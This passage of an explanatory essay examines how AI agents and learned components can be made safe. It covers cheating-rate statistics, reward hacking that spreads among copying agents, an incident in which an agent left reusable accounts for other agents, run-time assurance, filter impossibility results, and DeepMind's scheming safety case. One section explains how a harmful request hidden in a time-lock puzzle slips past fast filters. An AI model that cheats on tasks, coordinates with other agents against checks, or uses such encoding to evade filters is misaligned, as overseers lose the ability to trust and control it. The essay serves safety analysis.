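The figures are much weaker evidence about other tasks, because running a scenario 1,000 times still tests only that scenario. A rate of 0.8 per cent could mean a small chance of cheating in every scenario, or cheating in 20 per cent of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating at 25 times the published rate.

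Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all agents' tasks, the sample would be small. A model that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to 11 per cent of all tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. For a model that always cheats in half of all tasks and never in the rest, the rate measured on 25 tasks would often be off by as much as 20 percentage points. The scenarios aren't a random sample of the charity's work, so the charity can't apply even these wide margins to its own letters.

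A low rate of cheating also does not rule out other misconduct. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best figure in the tracker, but its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had the second-worst in the AISI challenges. The later model may have improved, or the two tests may measure different weaknesses.

### Agents that copy one another

A rate measured on agents working alone also may not hold when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to reduce cheating, and agents that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2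 per cent of the others.

Even when each agent rarely cheats, a large group can be likely to include at least one that does. If each of 256 agents had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on a task, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 87 per cent. The others might then copy it, and the group's average cheating rate could end up far above 0.8 per cent.

Something similar happened, unplanned, in the AISI incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. Separate runs of a test may therefore not be independent if agents can leave things for one another to find.

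## How are learned components made acceptable where failure costs lives?

Engineers in safety-critical industries design the rest of the system so that a bad decision by a learned component can't cause a disaster, and they rarely try to guarantee that the component itself will always behave well. The safety guarantee applies to the whole system, such as an aircraft, rather than to the component, so it still holds after the component is retrained and in situations where nobody has tested it. This approach requires a way to measure how close the system is to danger and an action known to be safe. Both are often missing for an agent that works on the open internet.

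### A backup that takes over in time

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this case to introduce run-time assurance, which has three parts:

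- A **primary controller** does the job. It can be a person, an ordinary program or a learned system, and the guarantee doesn't depend on verifying it.
- A **backup controller** is simple enough to verify and can bring the system back to safety.
- A **monitor** measures the state of the system and hands control to the backup before it is too late.

A common approach is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a primary controller with a backup. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, so it doesn't have to do the primary controller's job.

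The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

Suppose a learned controller flies a jet that must stay above a certain altitude, and the backup pulls up at *N* times the force of gravity. In the simplified flight equations of Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a jet with level wings and constant speed *V*, diving at an angle *θ*, loses this much height before it levels out:

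(*V*²/*g*) × ln((*N* − cos *θ*)/(*N* − 1))

At 200 metres per second, with *N* = 4, the jet loses about 180 metres pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 630 metres pulling out of a 60-degree one. If the controls take half a second to respond, it first falls another 50 or 87 metres. The monitor must therefore switch at least 230 metres above the floor in the shallower dive and 715 metres in the steeper one, plus a margin in case the learned controller steepens the dive at the last moment. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network.

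An abrupt switch can be disruptive, so Singletary and colleagues blend the two controllers' commands. Their software keeps simulating what would happen if the backup took over now. If *h* is the smallest safety margin in that simulation, the backup's share of control is

exp(−*βh*)

With *β* = 0.01 per metre, the backup's share of control is less than 1 per cent with 500 metres to spare, 37 per cent with 100 metres and 100 per cent with none. If the flight equations are right, the aircraft provably never leaves the set of states from which the backup can save it.

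Singletary and colleagues tested the method on a modified F-16 in September 2024. In one test, the software kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. The software passed all 14 planned tests. By the failure-free rule, 14 successes support only an upper limit of about 19 per cent on the failure rate, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof. The pilot was human, but the proof covers commands from any source.

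The equations ignore wind and treat the aircraft as a single point. They also imply that the actual g-force will stay within its limits if the commanded g-force does. In flight, the measured g-force briefly exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. This did no harm, but it is a good reason to leave a margin around a proven limit.

Run-time assurance also reduces performance, because the backup may take over when the learned controller would have coped. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss for mobile robots by choosing among several backups according to the situation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup's plans during operation, so the backup need not be proved safe in advance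 and can itself be a neural network.

Engineers can also bound a system's behaviour by storing corrections for the network's known mistakes. In the collision-avoidance design from *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the best networks need corrections for at most 3 per cent of the decision table. Even a poor network is safe in this design, though it needs more corrections. The method works only because engineers already had the right answer for every entry in the table. They lack such answers for most tasks that learned systems do.

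### When there is no altimeter

The charity's agent has no way to measure how close a message is to identifying a donor. The charity has a good backup before a message is sent, which is to hold it for staff, but none afterwards.

Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave records missing. On the open internet, the state of the system also includes what strangers know and what other people's software is doing. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, submitting nothing would have been safe, but a monitor would have had no sensor to detect whether the maintainer was real, so it would have had to block every submission, including legitimate ones.

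Designers can sometimes create a measurable limit. If the charity lets its agent spend at most £500 a day, the limit works much like the jet's altitude floor, because ordinary software can add up the payments and always decline the next one. The charity can limit the number of messages and files in the same way. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but a single permitted message can still reveal a donor's identity.

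### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what must not happen, and a verifier. An AI system proposes a plan or controller, and the verifier must prove that, in the model, the chance of breaking the specification is below a stated limit. The AI system can be as complicated as its developers like, because nobody uses its proposal without the proof.

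Suppose, with invented figures, that each unit of insulin from a pump lowers a patient's blood sugar by at most 3 millimoles per litre in the model, and that the specification requires blood sugar to stay above 4. If the sensor reads 10 and may be wrong by up to 0.5, the verifier can approve any dose below (9.5 − 4)/3, or about 1.83 units.

The main objection is that nobody can prove the model is accurate. If exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that each unit lowers blood sugar by 5, a dose of 1.8 units takes it from 10 to 1, which could kill. The proof is correct for the modelled patient but does not apply to this one. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that run-time assurance has the same problem, because its guarantee no longer applies when a real system departs significantly from its model.

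Defenders can reply that every engineering proof has this gap, including the one for the train, which assumed working brakes. An explicit model at least lets others examine its assumptions. Engineers can use ranges wide enough to cover the most sensitive patients and compare the model's predictions with measurements during use. If blood sugar falls faster than the model allows, the pump can stop. But insulin already in the body keeps working, so the pump has to detect the error early enough to prevent harm.

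This reply is stronger for machines than for people, because engineers can measure how much braking distances vary, whereas a fraudster looks for whatever the model leaves out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme on the idea in 2024, but the clearest working examples are narrow physical systems. In both the F-16 tests and Prebet and colleagues' work on cars, people wrote the model and the specification by hand for a few physical quantities. Modelling how strangers will react to an email well enough to support a proof would be a very different task.

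### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Where no physical limit is available, developers often put a filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts. The filter usually has to use much less compute than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such filter can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that 2¹⁰²⁴ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴ and skip the squaring. When the divisor is large enough, only the person who made the puzzle knows its factors, and everyone else has to do all the squarings in order.

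An attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. For example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The model decodes the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues show that even if every prompt were reworded, a code designed to survive the permitted changes would still get through.

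Ball and colleagues show that some models defeat every fast filter, which is weaker than their conclusion that nobody can achieve safety with filters outside the model. They accept that the model they construct is contrived, since it has to solve hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Their result for filters on outputs covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognise. It doesn't affect a filter that stops the charity's agent from attaching the donor file, because that harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is still a good reason not to treat a fast filter as a worst-case bound against determined attackers.

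### Rulebooks for programs

Agents also write programs, and a gatekeeper might approve each one before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what such a gatekeeper can achieve if every approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose a program must never open the donor file. If a program breaks this rule, a machine can confirm it by running the program for the number of steps it takes to open the file. But a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the file only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

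Pérez-Acle shows that every rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about the rulebook's own length. The example is a variant of the program that contradicts its own checker. It opens the file only if it finds that the rulebook has approved it. Any approval would therefore be false, so the rulebook never approves the program, and the program is safe because it never opens the file.

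The question can be answered if the program has a time limit, but a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as the program is allowed to run. So the charity might as well run the program in isolation and block any attempt to open the file, which is another example of run-time assurance.

The difficulty comes mostly from programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. A gatekeeper can also accept only programs that meet a simple rule, such as having no command for opening files, although this excludes some safe programs. The checker for extensions that run inside the Linux kernel similarly rejects any it can't prove safe.

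### What approvers ask for

In Europe, new aircraft need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It wants developers to state the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the training data represent them, test unusual cases, and keep monitoring the component in service. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the person has a workable role. EASA might not require approval of a tool used on the ground if someone independently checks all its output.

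None of this is yet a binding rule. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on advanced automation, including operations where no human is present.

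The technical standard meant to support such approvals is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

Even a finished standard may leave the hardest step unresolved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that EASA's guidance calls for measurable generalisation bounds, but the simple bound for a network with a million weights is useless. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on turning a system's operating conditions into requirements for the network. Developers have shown that some learned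 components can pass the existing process, but only up to the level for failures with "major" effects, which is well below the level for catastrophic failures.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for learned components in cars. It adds to the existing standards for faults and for systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. It requires manufacturers to trace safety requirements from the vehicle down to the learned component and its data, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't require a proof of how the network will behave. The specification is provisional, and the organisation has to review it after three years.

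American medical regulators have concentrated on retraining. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes to a device in advance, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will test them, and what harm they might do. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

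Suppose an approved plan lets a company retrain a system that detects bleeding in brain scans, as long as tests show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of cases. To pass a test on 400 new scans that show bleeding, the system can miss at most 12. Retraining under the plan is much faster than getting a new approval, but the company could abuse it by trying many versions. If it tested 20 versions that each really missed 5 per cent of cases, each on fresh scans, at least one would have about an even chance of passing by luck. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts.

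Chemical plants and refineries rely on IEC 61511, whose 2016 edition has no method for approving a trained network as part of a safety system. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. A plant can still use a network to run a process efficiently if a separate, conventional system shuts the process down when the pressure gets too high. *GURU* reports a similar position in nuclear power, where the US regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

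### Safety cases for general models

A general AI model has no single set of operating conditions to put in an application for approval. Developers have therefore begun to borrow the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why traditional safety cases don't transfer easily to AI. Aircraft engineers specify what each part should do and freeze the design before approval, whereas developers of general models discover many abilities only after training. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed it.

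In 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the clearest examples of a safety case, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case covers scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It uses tests to support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

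*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument but found that it didn't define "severe harm", describe the system's safeguards in enough detail, or make clear which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performs poorly on the tested tasks, but found only weak support for the claim that it lacks scheming abilities in real use.

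The reviewers also disputed the premise that harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Nobody hid anything in either case. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss exceeds it, and one counterexample is enough. The cases show that ordinary oversight can fail without much stealth, but not that stealth is irrelevant, since a scheming model would still have to get its change past review.

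Doubt about a premise can outweigh good test results. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that a model lacks stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacks awareness. If these doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 1 per cent. But if the reviewer is only 80 per cent sure that severe harm requires both, the chance that the safety argument fails somewhere is about 21 per cent. The doubts may also not be independent, since a model that deliberately did badly on tests could undermine both results.

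Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. They say the gaps in it reflect the state of the field, and they could find those gaps only because the company had published its reasoning. That is a strong argument for publishing safety cases, even if this one isn't good enough to justify a high-stakes deployment.

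### Nobody verifies a pilot

People who find these demands excessive often point out that nobody can prove a human operator safe either. Pilots, surgeons and drivers have no formal specification, and examiners see only a small sample of their work. This is a good argument against requiring a mathematical proof before any use of a learned system. If a learned driving system injures far fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's record suggests, refusing to use it until someone proves it safe would lead to avoidable deaths.

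A licensing test for humans relies on what examiners already know about people. Someone who can park and handle a junction can almost certainly also recognise a closed road. A learned system may pass the same test but lack an ability that almost every human candidate has, so its pass is weaker evidence of competence.

Barrett and colleagues note that copies of a learned system also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks has an independent 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a new privacy rule. About ten will get it wrong, and their colleagues will probably notice. If 1,000 copies of one model with the same 1 per cent chance replace them, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but an organisation that can cope with ten clerks getting the rule wrong may not survive 1,000 copies doing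 so.

Because any individual pilot can make mistakes, aviation regulators require two pilots on airliners, limit working hours, and add warning systems for the mistakes pilots are known to make. The system that saved the student over Arizona didn't require proof that the student would fly safely. A learned controller can be protected in the same way if its task has a measurable limit and a safe fallback. Otherwise, comparing it with humans requires measured failure rates, which few employers have. The charity, for example, would first have to find out how often its own staff reveal donors' details.
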